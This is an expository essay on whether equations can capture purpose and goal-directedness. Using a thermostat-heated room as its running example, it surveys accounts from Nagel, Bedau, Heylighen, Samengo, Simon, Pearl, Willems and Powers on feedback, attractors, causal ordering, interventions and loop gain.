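Here τ is roughly how long the element takes to respond. With this lag, the room can be at 19 °C while the element is still giving 3 kW, because the room was colder a few minutes earlier. P and T are therefore independent state variables, so the heater passes the test.

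The buffered solution can meet Nagel's requirement in the same way. Hydrogen ions and acetate take well under a microsecond to combine, but until they do, any concentration of one is compatible with any concentration of the other. A ball in a bowl can meet it too, because the bowl has to deform slightly under the ball before it pushes back. The requirement excludes these cases only if the observer ignores short delays, but then it also excludes the simple heater.

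Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, points out that Nagel's criterion is also relative to what is known. It requires only that no known law connect the variables, and Nagel accepted that the verdict could change as knowledge grew. In his historical example, people once thought that heavy bodies fell, and smoke rose, to reach their natural places, but better physics led them to reclassify both movements as undirected. The criterion may describe how people use the word "goal", but it is a poor test of whether a heater has one.

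Robert Van Gulick, another philosopher, suggested that in a goal-directed system the connection between disturbance and compensation must not be simple and direct. The marble's behaviour may be too simple to meet this condition. Bedau replies that making a system more complicated does not give it a goal. His example is a pendulum that hangs from another pendulum in a sealed chamber. A distant waterfall powers the electromagnet beneath it, and the length of its rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

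Bedau concludes that the missing ingredient is value. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble moves just as it would if the bowl were on a kitchen table, but its movement now helps the animal stay upright, and it is part of a goal-directed system. If he is right, no equation for the marble could show the difference.

Bedau's examples show that the marble's own dynamics are not enough for purpose. They are less conclusive against a larger set of equations, because the organ affects the animal's muscles, whereas a marble on a table has no such effect. Bedau anticipates this objection, replying that a bigger system need not have goals either, since a solar system can contain something like a marble in a bowl. His reply shows that size and complexity are not enough, but the particular connections between the organ and the animal's survival could still be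 enough, unless survival counts as a value that no physical description can include.

### Going downhill and taking the best path

A different approach is to look for a quantity that the system minimises. A ball in a bowl lowers its height, and a control engineer may design a heater to minimise its error. If a system's equations show that it moves towards an optimum, perhaps that optimum is its goal.

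For one variable, this is always possible. Take any smooth equation dx/dt = f(x) and define a potential function

V(x) = −∫ f(x) dx

V changes at the rate V′(x) times dx/dt, which equals −f(x)². This is never positive, so V falls until the system comes to rest, if it ever does. For the heated room when it is 0 °C outside, f(T) = 2(19 − T) and V(T) = (T − 19)². At 17 °C, V is 4 and falling at 16 an hour.

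Every equation of this form has a potential, so having one is no evidence of a goal. The room appears to minimise the square of its temperature's distance from 19 °C. The same method gives the room with the reversed sensor a potential of −0.9(T − 19)², so that room appears to seek a temperature as far from 19 °C as possible. A lump of radioactive material, whose atoms decay at a rate proportional to their number, appears to seek to have none left.

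With two or more variables, a potential is a real restriction. The effect of x on the rate of change of y must equal the effect of y on the rate of change of x. The restriction favours the wrong systems, though. A ball rolling through syrup in a round bowl satisfies it. A heater that accumulates past error, so as to remove the last degree of shortfall, does not:

C dT/dt = −k(T − T_out) + P

dP/dt = K(r − T)

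The positive constant K sets how fast the heater accumulates the error. More power warms the room faster, but a warmer room makes the power fall. These two effects have opposite signs, which makes the feedback negative, so they cannot be equal. Requiring only some quantity that falls until the system comes to rest is again too weak, because mathematicians can construct one for any linear system that settles down.

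Mechanics has a principle that looks even more purposive. The action is a body's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over every moment of its journey. The body follows a path for which small changes that keep the same start and finish make no first-order difference to the action.

Suppose someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up and catches it one second later. It rises about 1.2 metres, and the action is about −4 joule-seconds. The action would have been 0 if the ball had stayed in the hand for that second, or if it had risen twice as high and still come back in one second. The real path has the lowest action of the three, which can make the motion look purposive.

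Newton's laws give the same path from the ball's starting position and speed, without using its end point. The ball also does nothing to reach that point. If a gust blows it sideways, it lands somewhere else, and its new path has stationary action relative to the new landing place. A frictionless pendulum also obeys the principle of stationary action, but it never settles anywhere. Suppes recounts that Nagel argued teleological explanation is not peculiar to biology, because such principles put classical mechanics in teleological language. But if classical mechanics can be described this way, using such language commits us to little.

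### Fields, attractors and lost information

Recent accounts mostly keep the older signs of goal-directedness and try to explain them. The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock propose that plastic and persistent behaviour comes from a field larger than the thing it directs. A torpedo moves within the sound field of a ship, and a bacterium within a gradient of food. Wherever either strays, it is still in the field, which can direct it back. Gestalt psychologists had used fields in a similar way, but McShea and Babcock apply the idea to everything that seems to have a goal, including evolution.

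The ball in the bowl seems to fit this description, since gravity and the bowl surround and direct it. McShea and Babcock can accept this, because they do not restrict goal-directedness to living things and treat it as a matter of degree. The ball would be only very slightly goal-directed, since it has little freedom to depart from its path. The heater is harder for them to explain. Its sensor responds to the temperature of the surrounding air, but nothing in the air is at 20 °C or marks that temperature as the target. The dial, which is part of the heater, sets that target.

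The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen starts instead from the mathematical idea of an attractor, a state or set of states that a system approaches from many starting points. Ashby had claimed that all isolated systems of his kind go towards equilibrium. In a modern criticism, the web page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* points out that some chaotic mechanical systems wander over almost all their possible states, and suggests replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor".

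Heylighen treats a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium, meaning one that the system can maintain only with a supply of energy. This excludes the ball at the bottom of the bowl, the pendulum hanging still and the buffered solution in a sealed bottle, since none of them needs energy to stay as it is. The room, by contrast, needs 1.9 kW to stay at 19 °C when the air outside is colder. Ashby had already made a similar distinction when he set aside cubes and cones at rest, which have a fixed quantity of energy, in favour of systems with a plentiful supply.

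The heater stuck at 1.9 kW still meets the condition. The room it warms is just as far from equilibrium, and 19 °C is an attractor for it too. If someone airs the room, it returns to 19 °C, although most of the recovery takes ten hours instead of half an hour. A whirlpool above a bath's plughole also depends on a steady flow and re-forms after a hand passes through it. Requiring an energy supply is therefore useful, but it does not distinguish systems that use energy to respond to a disturbance from those that merely use energy.

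Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, begins with the fact that a goal-directed system reaches the same end state from many starting states. Once it has arrived, its state no longer shows where it began. But the basic laws of physics are reversible and so preserve that information, which must have moved outside the chosen system.

Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left, until all the gas is on the left. Someone who watches only the gas could say that it "wants" to shrink. But the demon has had to record where each molecule was, and if its memory counts as part of the system, no information has been lost and there is no goal.

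The heated room behaves similarly. Suppose it is 0 °C outside, and the room starts one evening at 17 °C and another at 19.5 °C. After five hours the two temperatures differ by about a ten-thousandth of a degree, so a thermometer can hardly show which evening it is. The room started the second evening with an extra 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so its heater used 2.375 kilowatt-hours less electricity and its walls leaked 0.125 kilowatt-hours more heat. The electricity meter therefore still records most of the difference that has disappeared from the room. If the system includes the meter and the air outside, the two evenings do not end in the same state.

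On Samengo's account, an observer can also ascribe a goal to the ball in the bowl, provided that the syrup, which carries away the ball's energy as heat, is outside the system. She accepts that any local loss of this kind is enough. Cases differ in whether ascribing a goal is worthwhile. People do it when the source of order is hidden or too difficult to track, and when the ascription predicts well. If the demon regularly stops working, "the gas wants to shrink" becomes a worse model. An observer who can see the bowl gains almost nothing by saying that the ball wants to reach the bottom.

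Bedau had objected to a similar earlier view, on which a system has a goal only if people take an interest in it. Bedau argued that there are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and that caring where a marble comes to rest does not give it a goal. Samengo's version escapes part of this objection, because an observer cannot make just any process lose information by choosing a boundary. The equations determine whether many starting states lead to one end state within a given boundary, but not where the boundary should be. For example, a boundary around the air in the room yields a goal of about 19 °C whether the heater is working or stuck at 1.9 kW.

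## Whether equations can express one-way control

Definitions of purpose by stability, plasticity or attractors leave out an obvious difference between the dial and the room, which is that the dial has one-way control over the room's temperature. Turning the dial up from 20 to 21 °C makes the room almost a degree warmer, but warming the room with a camping stove doesn't move the dial.

One can argue that no equation could express this relation:

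1. An equation states that two quantities are equal, and one can solve it for any variable in it.
2. The physical interactions that equations describe are mutual. The earth pulls the moon exactly as hard as the moon pulls the earth.
3. The setting controls the room, and the room does not control the setting.
4. So the equations leave out the controlling relation, and anyone who wants to describe it needs words such as "setting", "command" or "aim".

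The room's own equation seems to bear this out. Solved for the setting, it becomes

r = T + [C dT/dt + k(T − T_out)] / G

Suppose the room is at 18 °C and warming by two degrees an hour while it is 0 °C outside. The formula then gives a setting of r = 18 + 3.8/1.9, or 20 °C. Someone who couldn't read the dial could work out the setting with a thermometer and a watch. Mathematically, the setting and the room's behaviour are each a function of the other.

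### A formula without causes

Bertrand Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, took a similar view of physics as a whole. He thought philosophers were wrong to treat causation as an axiom of science, since the word "cause" never appears in an advanced science such as gravitational astronomy. Where bodies attract one another, he wrote, "there is merely a formula". Anyone who knows their positions and velocities at one instant can in theory calculate their positions at any other, earlier or later. In this logical sense, which Perry also discussed, the future determines the past too.

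Russell also argued that the apparent asymmetry between cause and effect is an illusion. An effect such as a man's death seems to have many possible causes, while a cause seems to have only one effect, because "his death" is a narrow and vague description. If the cause is drinking a dose of arsenic and the effect is the whole state of the world five minutes later, one cause has many possible effects. Russell traced the idea that causes compel or operate on things to human will, since compulsion involves a thwarted desire. On this view, when we say that the dial controls the room, the direction of control may come from the person who turns the dial.

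He thought physics leaves room for purposes. He called a system mechanical if purely material facts determine its course, and teleological, broadly, if desires come true in it. A mechanical system could fulfil every wish or none, so proving that the world is mechanical would not settle whether it is teleological.

Russell was right that the law of gravitation contains no term for "cause", but astronomers can use the law to answer questions about control. If the moon were twice as far away, its tide-raising force would be an eighth as strong. If someone could stop the tides, the moon's orbit would hardly change, since the tides now push the moon away by only about 3.8 cm a year. The earth and moon exert equal and opposite forces on each other, but the effects are very unequal, and astronomers can use the law to calculate both. *Notions of cause* (2007), a reply to Russell in a philosophy journal,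 objects to another part of his argument, a version of reductionism that was plausible in 1913 but no longer is.

### Laws as constraints

*Remarks on Modeling Interconnected Systems*, by the control theorist Jan Willems, is a short restatement of a long article he published in 2007. In it, Willems criticises his field for starting from inputs and outputs. He argues that physical laws specify which values can occur together, not which variables cause others. The gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without making any of them the cause. Similarly, nothing in an electrical resistor makes either the voltage or the current the input. If the resistance is 10 ohms, a supply that fixes the voltage at 5 volts produces a current of half an amp, and a supply that fixes the current at half an amp produces a voltage of 5 volts.

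Willems proposed describing a system by its "behavior", meaning the set of all histories of its variables that the laws allow. Connecting two systems means making them share variables. Joining two thermal systems, for example, makes their temperatures equal at the joint and makes the heat leaving one equal to the heat entering the other. He pointed out that even welding two pieces of metal together is hard to represent with diagrams of inputs and outputs. If force is the input and position the output for each piece, welding equates an input with an input, which such diagrams forbid.

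Zerz (2008) explains in *Behavioral Systems Theory* that the behavioral approach can still derive a split into inputs and outputs from a system's law, but that the law generally allows several valid interpretations of cause and effect. In the heated room, for example, the equation gives the room's temperature over time from any history of the dial and the weather, provided the starting temperature is known. It also gives the dial's history from any smooth history of the room's temperature and the weather.

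Willems's argument is strong for walls, resistors and tanks of water but weaker for thermostats. He partly conceded this when he allowed that the input-output view may suit signal processing and certain aspects of feedback control. Lorch and Tan (2018), in *The Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory*, list the cases for which he considered his own approach not quite adequate, including sensors and actuators connected by a controller, devices that respond to external commands, switches, and the reactions of people and animals. The heater has a sensor, a controller and a dial for commands, so his argument leaves open how to describe the dial.

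### Simon's causal ordering

The economist Herbert Simon published a method in 1953 for finding a causal order in a set of equations. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, give a modern version. The method first separates the variables that something outside the system determines, called exogenous, from those that the equations have to determine, called endogenous. It then proceeds as follows:

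1. Find the smallest group of equations that contains exactly as many endogenous variables as equations.
2. Put those variables into a cluster, since one can solve for them together.
3. Draw an arrow to the cluster from every variable outside it that appears in its equations.
4. Treat the variables in the cluster as known, and repeat with the remaining equations.

Suppose electricity costs 30 pence per kilowatt-hour, and let M be the cost of running the heater in pounds per hour. In the steady state,

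P = G(r − T)

P = k(T − T_out)

M = 0.3 P

The setting and the weather are exogenous, which leaves T, P and M. No equation contains only one of these, but the first two equations contain only T and P, so T and P form a cluster with arrows from r and T_out. The equation for the cost then has one unknown left, so M forms a cluster of its own, with an arrow from P. The order is therefore from the setting and the weather to the temperature and power, and from the power to the cost. A rise in the price of electricity would change M without changing T. (The occupant might respond by turning down the dial, but no equation here describes the occupant.)

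The cluster has no internal order, which is reasonable because the room and the heater affect each other. The arrow from r to the cluster expresses one-way control, and nothing in the method refers to a purpose.

A critic can object that the direction came from the decision to call the setting exogenous. Blom and colleagues make this point themselves with the example of a room's temperature and the reading of a thermometer in it. An equation stating that the two are equal gives no causal direction. The temperature causes the reading if the temperature is exogenous, but the reading causes the temperature if the reading is exogenous, which would usually be absurd. Simon's method carries a direction from the exogenous variables through the rest of the model, but someone has to choose which variables are exogenous first.

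Simon acknowledged in *Models of Man* (1957), as quoted on the website AZ Quotes, that his causal concepts refer to a model and not to the "real" world it is meant to describe. The economist Stephen LeRoy raises a similar difficulty about theories that begin with a diagram of causal arrows. He suspects that economists distrust these theories because it is unclear where the arrows come from, since economists derive their models from assumptions about things like preferences and markets, and no arrows appear in the derivations.

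For the heater, at least, calling the setting exogenous has a physical basis. The dial stays where someone leaves it, even when the room's temperature changes. One can state this as a further equation, dr/dt = 0, and test it by warming the room and checking whether the dial moves.

### Changing one equation at a time

Testing the dial in this way is an intervention. Woodward's account of causation relies on interventions, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to represent them in equations. In Pearl's system each variable has its own structural equation, with that variable alone on the left and its direct causes on the right. To represent an intervention that fixes a variable, Pearl replaces that variable's equation with one setting it to the chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

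Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, show how to derive structural equations from equations of operation. The method works on the heater whose element takes time to warm up:

C dT/dt = −k(T − T_out) + P

τ dP/dt = G(r − T) − P

Setting both rates of change to zero, and solving each equation for the variable whose rate it originally gave, produces

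T = T_out + P/k

P = G(r − T)

The dial's equation is r = 20, and the weather's is T_out = 0. The steady states after various interventions are then easy to calculate.

| Intervention | Equation replaced | Room | Power | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 19 °C | 1.9 kW | 20 °C |
| Fix the power at 1 kW | The heater's | 10 °C | 1 kW | 20 °C |
| Hold the room at 18 °C | The room's | 18 °C | 3.8 kW | 20 °C |
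| Turn the dial to 21 °C | The dial's | 19.95 °C | 1.995 kW | 21 °C |

The heater stuck at 1.9 kW is the same kind of intervention, except that a fault causes it. The table also shows that the room's temperature and the power each respond to changes in the other, while the setting responds to neither. So one can define A as having one-way control over B if some intervention on A changes B and no intervention on B changes A.

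This answers the claim that an equation has no direction because it can be solved for any variable. The formula for r in terms of T can correctly be used to infer the setting, but it isn't the dial's structural equation. If it were, holding the room at 18 °C would move the dial. Pearl, quoted by Mooij and colleagues, explains that ordinary algebraic equations matter only for the solutions of the whole set, whereas each structural equation holds by itself, and any subset of them is a valid model under some set of interventions.

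Some relations still run both ways when someone intervenes. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a row of weights joined by springs between two fixed ends. With two weights and three equal springs, moving either weight by a centimetre shifts the other by half a centimetre. In another of their examples, rabbits and wolves affect each other's numbers. If a warden keeps the number of wolves constant by shooting any surplus and releasing wolves from a reserve, the wolves still affect the rabbits, but the rabbits no longer affect the number of wolves.

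The warden has a purpose, so the definition of intervention might seem to reintroduce purpose. There is also a mathematical reason to suspect this. According to Mooij and colleagues, one way to hold a variable X at ξ is to add κ(ξ − X) to its rate of change, which amounts to adding a part that monitors X and corrects deviations from ξ by negative feedback. As κ grows, the new term overrides everything else that affects X, so a perfect intervention is the limiting case of a very strong thermostat. In the heated room, adding κ(18 − T) with κ at 198 per hour would bring the temperature to 18.01 °C.

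But a large enough tank of water at 18 °C, connected to the room through a very good conductor, would supply the same term. Mooij and colleagues also present the feedback as one of many ways to intervene. The definition requires only that something replace the variable's usual equation, and a jammed switch can do this without anybody intending it.

### When the steady state misleads

Each equation of operation has on its left side the rate of change of the variable it governs. Once the rates are set to zero, the equations no longer show which variable each one governs. Mooij and colleagues point out that unlabelled equilibrium equations are not enough to predict the effects of interventions, because nobody can tell which equation to replace. They therefore label each equation with the variable it governs.

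Blom and colleagues illustrate what can happen without labels by running Simon's method on a bathtub, an example that Simon had used with Yumi Iwasaki. Water flows in from the tap at a constant rate and out through the drain. The tap and the size of the drain are exogenous. Once the level is steady:

- The outflow must equal the inflow, so the outflow depends only on the tap.
- The pressure must be enough to push that outflow through the drain, so it depends on the outflow and the drain.
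- The depth must be enough to produce that pressure, so it depends on the pressure and on gravity.

The order runs from outflow to pressure to depth. While the bath is filling, the influence runs the other way, because deeper water presses harder and so drains faster.

The ordering is still correct for some questions. If someone moved the bath to the moon, the outflow and pressure would end up the same as on earth, and only the depth would change, to about six times as great if the bath were tall enough. A wider drain would lower the water without changing the final outflow. The depth does still affect the outflow, since emptying a bucket into the bath makes the water drain faster until the level settles. Blom and colleagues prove that, if the equations have unique solutions, the ordering gives the effects of changing an equation and of some, but not all, interventions that fix variables.

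The heater that accumulates past error misleads in the same way. Its equations were

C dT/dt = −k(T − T_out) + P

dP/dt = K(r − T)

In the steady state the second equation reduces to T = r, which contains only one endogenous variable. Under Simon's method, the setting is therefore the only cause of the room's temperature, and the room's temperature and the weather are the causes of the power. Much of this is right. If the temperature outside drops from 0 to −10 °C, the room returns to 20 °C and the power rises from 2 to 3 kW. But the method also makes the heater's power seem to have no effect on the room's temperature, although fixing the power at 3 kW when it is 0 °C outside would take the room to 30 °C.

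Even the direction of the room temperature's effect on the heater is wrong if it is inferred from records of many settled evenings. When it is 0 °C outside, a room set to 22 °C settles at 22 °C and needs 2.2 kW, and a higher setting needs more power, so warmer rooms go with higher power in these records. But if guests add half a kilowatt of body heat, the room at first becomes slightly too warm, which makes the heater cut its power to 1.5 kW.

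In *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, Blom and Mooij (2021) study systems like this, in which a variable responds at first to a lasting change and then returns to its old value. They show that such systems can mislead programs that infer causes from statistical data. In records from the settled evenings, the room's temperature would be unrelated to the weather, and the power would be related to both. From this pattern, a program would normally infer that the temperature and the weather are separate causes of the power, so it would draw an arrow from the temperature to the power and none in the other direction. Blom and Mooij tested their method on a model of protein signalling in cells, using simulations and real measurements.

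Labels solve the problem for this heater, because they show that the equation T = r came from the equation for the power. Fixing the power removes that equation, so the setting no longer determines the temperature. However, the heater's labelled equations cannot be turned into Pearl's structural equations, because the power does not appear in its own equation. If someone held the room at 21 °C, the accumulated error would steadily lower the power until it settled at the heater's limit of zero.

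The steady-state equations can hide or even reverse the direction of control, but the equations of operation they are derived from do not. Setting the rates to zero removes this information, so its loss is not a limitation of mathematics in general.

### A tank in place of the heater

The tank of water at 20 °C is a harder test, because it gives the room the same equation as the proportional heater, with G now measuring how well the plate conducts heat. The equations for the tank and the dial are different, however. Write W for the temperature of the water and C_w for the tank's heat capacity, and suppose that the tank loses heat only to the room. Then

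C_w dW/dt = −G(W − T)

while the dial has dr/dt = 0. Take a tank with a capacity of 100 kWh per kelvin, which is about 86 tonnes of water. With the room at 19 °C, it supplies 1.9 kW and so cools by 0.019 degrees an hour. Nobody would notice this in an evening. After a week at 0 °C outside, the tank would be down to about 17 °C and the room to about 16 °C, while the dial would still be at 20 °C and the heated room at 19 °C.

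The table below shows the difference by listing which variable's rate of change depends on which. Each number is the change in one thing's rate of warming, in degrees per hour, for each degree the other is warmer. For the heater, the "other" is the dial setting.

| What warms the room | Effect of the dial or tank on the room | Effect of the room on the dial or tank |
|---|---|---|
| Heater | 1.9 | 0 |
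| Tank of 100 kWh/K | 1.9 | 0.019 |
| Tank of 10,000 kWh/K | 1.9 | 0.00019 |

Control is one-way when the dial setting r affects how fast the room temperature T changes, but T has no effect on how r changes. In symbols, ∂(dT/dt)/∂r = G/C, which is not zero, and ∂(dr/dt)/∂T = 0. The room must also have no indirect effect on the setting. If an occupant turns the dial down whenever the room gets stuffy, the room does affect the setting, and a model that includes the occupant will show this.

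As the tank grows, its entry approaches zero, and the two cases converge. The largest tank in the table would cool by only about 0.03 degrees in a week. Heat still flows at 1.9 kW per degree in both directions, but the tank's huge heat capacity makes the effect on its temperature negligible, just as the moon's large mass makes the effect of the tides' pull on its motion negligible.

The zeros also depend on the choice of variables. Suppose someone describes the heated room, when it is 0 °C outside, by the sum u = r + T and the difference v = r − T. The equations become

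du/dt = −0.05u + 1.95v

dv/dt = 0.05u − 1.95v

and every entry in the table is now different from zero. The opposite is possible too. In the room with the 100 kWh/K tank, the quantity T + 105W decays very nearly at a fixed rate of its own. A description that uses this quantity in place of W has a zero in it, although the room and the tank affect each other.

Someone who has only the equations could therefore find one-way control where there is none, or miss it where it exists. The reply must be that r and T belong to separate parts, the dial and the air. Someone can turn the dial without touching the air, but changing u while leaving v alone requires adjusting both. The form of the equations doesn't include this information, but it is still physical and doesn't mention what anyone wants.

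An observer cannot tell from the room's temperature whether a heater or a very large tank is warming it, unless the temperature rises above 20 °C, when the tank would absorb heat and the heater would only switch off. The observer can tell by intervening on the parts. If someone puts a thick insulating cap over the heater's sensor just before the cold spell, the sensor stays at 19 °C for a while and the power stays at 1.9 kW, so the room starts cooling towards 9 °C. The tank has no separate sensor to cover. Its closest equivalent is the plate, and covering half of that halves the heat flow itself.

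The heater and the tank also differ in where their energy comes from. Holding the room at 19 °C for a day takes 45.6 kWh. The heater draws all of this through the electricity meter and none from the dial. The tank draws it all from its water, whose temperature acts as the setting, so heating the room cools the water and reduces the tank's ability to control the room.

### How a small part can control a large one

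A tank must be enormous to be nearly unaffected by the room, whereas a dial can weigh a few grams because the heater acts as an amplifier. A weak signal adjusts a transistor or closes a switch, which regulates the flow of energy from a separate supply, the mains. If the sensor circuit uses a thousandth of a watt and the heater gives 1.9 kW, the heater's power is nearly two million times the signal's.

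A lever with arms of unequal length can multiply a force by ten, but it reduces the movement to a tenth, so it adds no power. Pushing down on either end moves the other. In an amplifier, by contrast, the output energy does not have to come from the input, so the designer can make the input nearly insensitive to what happens at the output.

Lorch and Tan argue that the ideal amplifier poses a difficulty for Willems's framework. The textbook law is y = Kx, where x is the input voltage and y is the output voltage. Treating this law only as a constraint on x and y implies that someone could drive the amplifier backwards. With K = 100, connecting a 10-volt source to the output would produce 0.1 volts at the input, which doesn't happen in real amplifiers.

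They suggest that Willems might answer by dividing the amplifier into transistors, and modelling each transistor by simpler electrical elements. This would give a more realistic model, with at least ten times as many components. A smaller correction may be enough to remove the false prediction. Suppose the input draws no current, the output delivers a current i, and the amplifier has an output resistance R. Then

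y = Kx − Ri

If x is 0.1 volts and R is 1 ohm, the output is 10 volts when it delivers no current. Forcing the output down to 9 volts makes it deliver 1 amp, but x stays at 0.1 volts. The problem arose because the law omitted the output current, so it doesn't show that equations can't describe an amplifier.

In a real device, the effect of the controlled part on its controller is never exactly zero. In a steam-engine governor that moves the valve directly, a stiff valve pushes back on the whirling arms and disturbs them. One degree of extra warmth in the room widens a plastic dial 4 cm across by about three thousandths of a millimetre, which may shift the setting slightly. The zero in the equations is an ordinary approximation, like ignoring a falling apple's pull on the earth, and means that the effect is too small to matter for the calculation.

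The ability to express one-way control without mentioning purpose doesn't make it a sign of purpose. A stone lying in the sun has an equation of the form

c dθ/dt = aI − h(θ − T_air)

where θ is the stone's temperature, I is the strength of the sunlight, and c, a and h are constants. More sunlight makes the stone warmer. Warming the stone with a blowtorch makes no measurable difference to the sun. The sun therefore controls the stone's temperature in the same one-way sense as the dial controls the room's, and outside energy makes this possible in both cases, but nobody supposes that the sun is trying to warm the stone.

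Similarly, in the heated room, the weather affects the room's temperature, but the heat that leaks out through the walls has no noticeable effect on the weather. The setting r and the outside temperature T_out are therefore both one-way influences. The steady room temperature is a weighted average of the two, with 95% of the weight on the setting, but the larger weight doesn't identify the setting as the goal either. If the heater gave only 0.05 kW per degree, two-thirds of the weight would be on the outside temperature, but 20 °C would still be the setting and the outside temperature would still be a disturbance.

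## Testing which variable a system controls

When the air outside the heated room cools by ten degrees and the room cools by only half a degree, something must be opposing the change. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, based a test on this kind of shortfall. An experimenter disturbs a variable, calculates how far it would move if nothing opposed the disturbance, and compares that with how far it actually moves. Powers intended the test mainly for people and animals. According to his wider theory, perceptual control theory, they act to keep what they sense at values that come from inside them.

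### Loop gain

Powers began without assuming that the system has a purpose, or even that it has feedback. He treated it as a link between an input quantity q_i, which affects its senses, and an output quantity q_o, which it affects. A disturbing quantity q_d also acts on the input. The system equation and the environment equation are

q_o = f(q_i)

q_i = g(q_o) + h(q_d)

The function f describes the organism or machine. The functions g and h describe its surroundings, where g is the effect of the output on the input and h is the effect of the disturbance on the input. Powers assumed that everything changes slowly enough for the system to stay close to its steady state.

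Let q_i* be the value of the input when there is no net disturbance, and q_o* the output that goes with it. Changes from these values obey

q_o − q_o* = U(q_i − q_i*)

q_i − q_i* = V(q_o − q_o*) + h(q_d)

U is the change in output per unit change in input, and V is the change in input per unit change in output. Both may vary with the size of the change, so f and g need not be straight lines. Putting the first equation into the second gives

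q_i = q_i* + h(q_d) / (1 − UV)

g(q_o) = q_i* + [UV / (1 − UV)] h(q_d)

The product UV is the loop gain. If it is large and negative, 1/(1 − UV) is close to zero and UV/(1 − UV) is close to −1, which leaves

q_i ≈ q_i*

g(q_o) ≈ q_i* − h(q_d)

The output changes by almost exactly the amount that cancels the disturbance, and the input hardly moves.

In the heated room, where the input is the temperature and the output is the heater's power, UV is −1.9 × 10 = −19, the loop gain found earlier. If 0 °C outside counts as no disturbance, q_i* is 19 °C, and the formula gives the same fall as before, 10/20 or half a degree, when the outside air cools by 10 degrees. The heater makes up the other 9.5 degrees by supplying an extra 0.95 kW.

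With a loop gain of −1, the formula gives h(q_d)/2, so half the disturbance remains. Powers (1990) sets this as a puzzle in *DEMO2*, a computer tutorial, since common sense suggests that the output would seem to match the disturbance. It doesn't, because as the output reduces the error, it also reduces the signal that drives it. At a loop gain of −50, only about 2% of the disturbance remains.

Powers divided systems into three classes by their loop gain:

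- **Zero.** The output has no effect on the input, so q_o = f(h(q_d)). This is the classical picture of stimulus and response. Powers doubted that any organism fits it in normal circumstances, because what animals do nearly always changes what they sense.
- **Positive.** The output adds to the disturbance. At a loop gain of 0.5 the input moves twice as far as it would without feedback, and at 0.9 it moves ten times as far. At 1 or more the system is unstable and the formula gives false answers. For the heater with the reversed sensor, whose loop gain is +19, it implies that a cold spell would make the room half a degree warmer.
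- **Negative.** The output opposes the disturbance. Powers argued that most behaviour belongs here, because organisms respond strongly to small changes in what they sense, and a strong positive loop would make them unstable. He accepted that only detailed investigation can settle a particular case.

Some psychologists accept that responses affect later stimuli, but treat behaviour as a chain in which a stimulus produces a response, which then produces the next stimulus. Powers showed that calculating behaviour this way fails when the loop gain is −1 or more negative. Suppose the room first cooled to 9 °C in the cold spell, and the heater then jumped to the 20.9 kW that its law gives for that temperature. The room would then warm towards 199 °C. The calculation works if the output moves only part of the way to its new value at each step. The best fraction is 1/(1 − UV), which for the heater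 is a twentieth. A twentieth of the way from 1.9 to 20.9 kW is 2.85 kW, the output at which the heater settles.

### The behavioural illusion

Solving the result for the output gives

q_o ≈ g⁻¹[q_i* − h(q_d)]

where g⁻¹ is the inverse of g and gives the output needed for a particular effect on the input. The function f, which describes the system, has dropped out. An experimenter who varies the disturbance and records the behaviour will find a regular law connecting them, and may take it for a law of the organism when it mostly describes the surroundings. Powers called this the behavioural illusion.

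The effect is strong in the heated room. Each one-degree drop in outdoor temperature raises the heater's power by 95 watts. Doubling the strength of the heater's response raises this figure only to about 97 watts, but doubling the leak through the walls raises it to 181 watts, so a plot of power against outdoor temperature mostly shows how much heat the walls leak.

Powers's own example was a bird with eyes fixed in its head that turns to follow a passing bug. On a stimulus-response account, the bug's position (the distal stimulus) produces an image on the retina (the proximal stimulus), which triggers the muscles. It is hard to see how the image could specify such a precise turn, because it hardly moves if the head keeps up with the bug. The precision comes from geometry, since a degree of head movement shifts the image exactly as far as a degree of bug movement does.

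Powers applied the same reasoning to a rat that gets one pellet of food for every n presses of a lever. If the rat keeps its food at two pellets a minute, it must press 20 times a minute when n is 10 and 40 times when n is 20. If the experimenter also drops one free pellet a minute into the dish, the 40 presses should fall to 20, and with two free pellets the rat should stop. Powers said that observations agreed with this, although he allowed that the effort demanded by extreme schedules would be a further disturbance. The same system with the same reference value would produce both 20 and 40 presses a minute, although an experimenter who saw the pressing double might say that the rat had changed its behaviour.

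Fatigue can be hidden in the same way, as Powers (1989) explains in *Living Control Systems*. A driver holds a car door partly open against a steady force of 5 kilograms. If his arm pulls 100 grams harder for each degree of error, the door swings 50 degrees out of place, but at 10,000 grams per degree it moves only half a degree. If he started at 50,000 grams per degree and fatigue cut that by nine-tenths, the door would still be only one degree out of place, but soon afterwards his grip would seem to fail suddenly.

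The illusion is never complete, because no real control loop has infinite gain. The half degree by which the room cools depends on the heater's response, so an observer who knows how leaky the walls are can calculate that response from it. The experimenter has to infer the system's properties from the small errors that remain, because the large, regular changes in output reveal little about them.

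### Holding a cursor still

Powers tested the analysis on people but did not state how many. A practised subject sat at a screen and held a stick that pivoted near the elbow. A short bar of light, the cursor, moved up and down over a fixed grid of dots. Sixty times a second, a computer set the cursor's position to the sum of the handle's position and a slowly varying random number. The subject could detect that number only through its effect on the cursor. A critic had suggested that people were memorising the regular disturbances in earlier runs, so Powers used a random sequence that would not repeat for 37,000 hours.

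Powers began each run without a disturbance to measure q_i*, then applied the disturbance for a minute. When he asked subjects to keep the cursor level with the middle row of dots, the cursor's typical error was about 2% of full scale, and the handle's movements were nearly a mirror image of the disturbance. The simulation that best fitted the data had a loop gain with a magnitude of at least 30, which would let through about 3% of a disturbance. Subjects did just as well when he asked them to choose another position and hold the cursor there.

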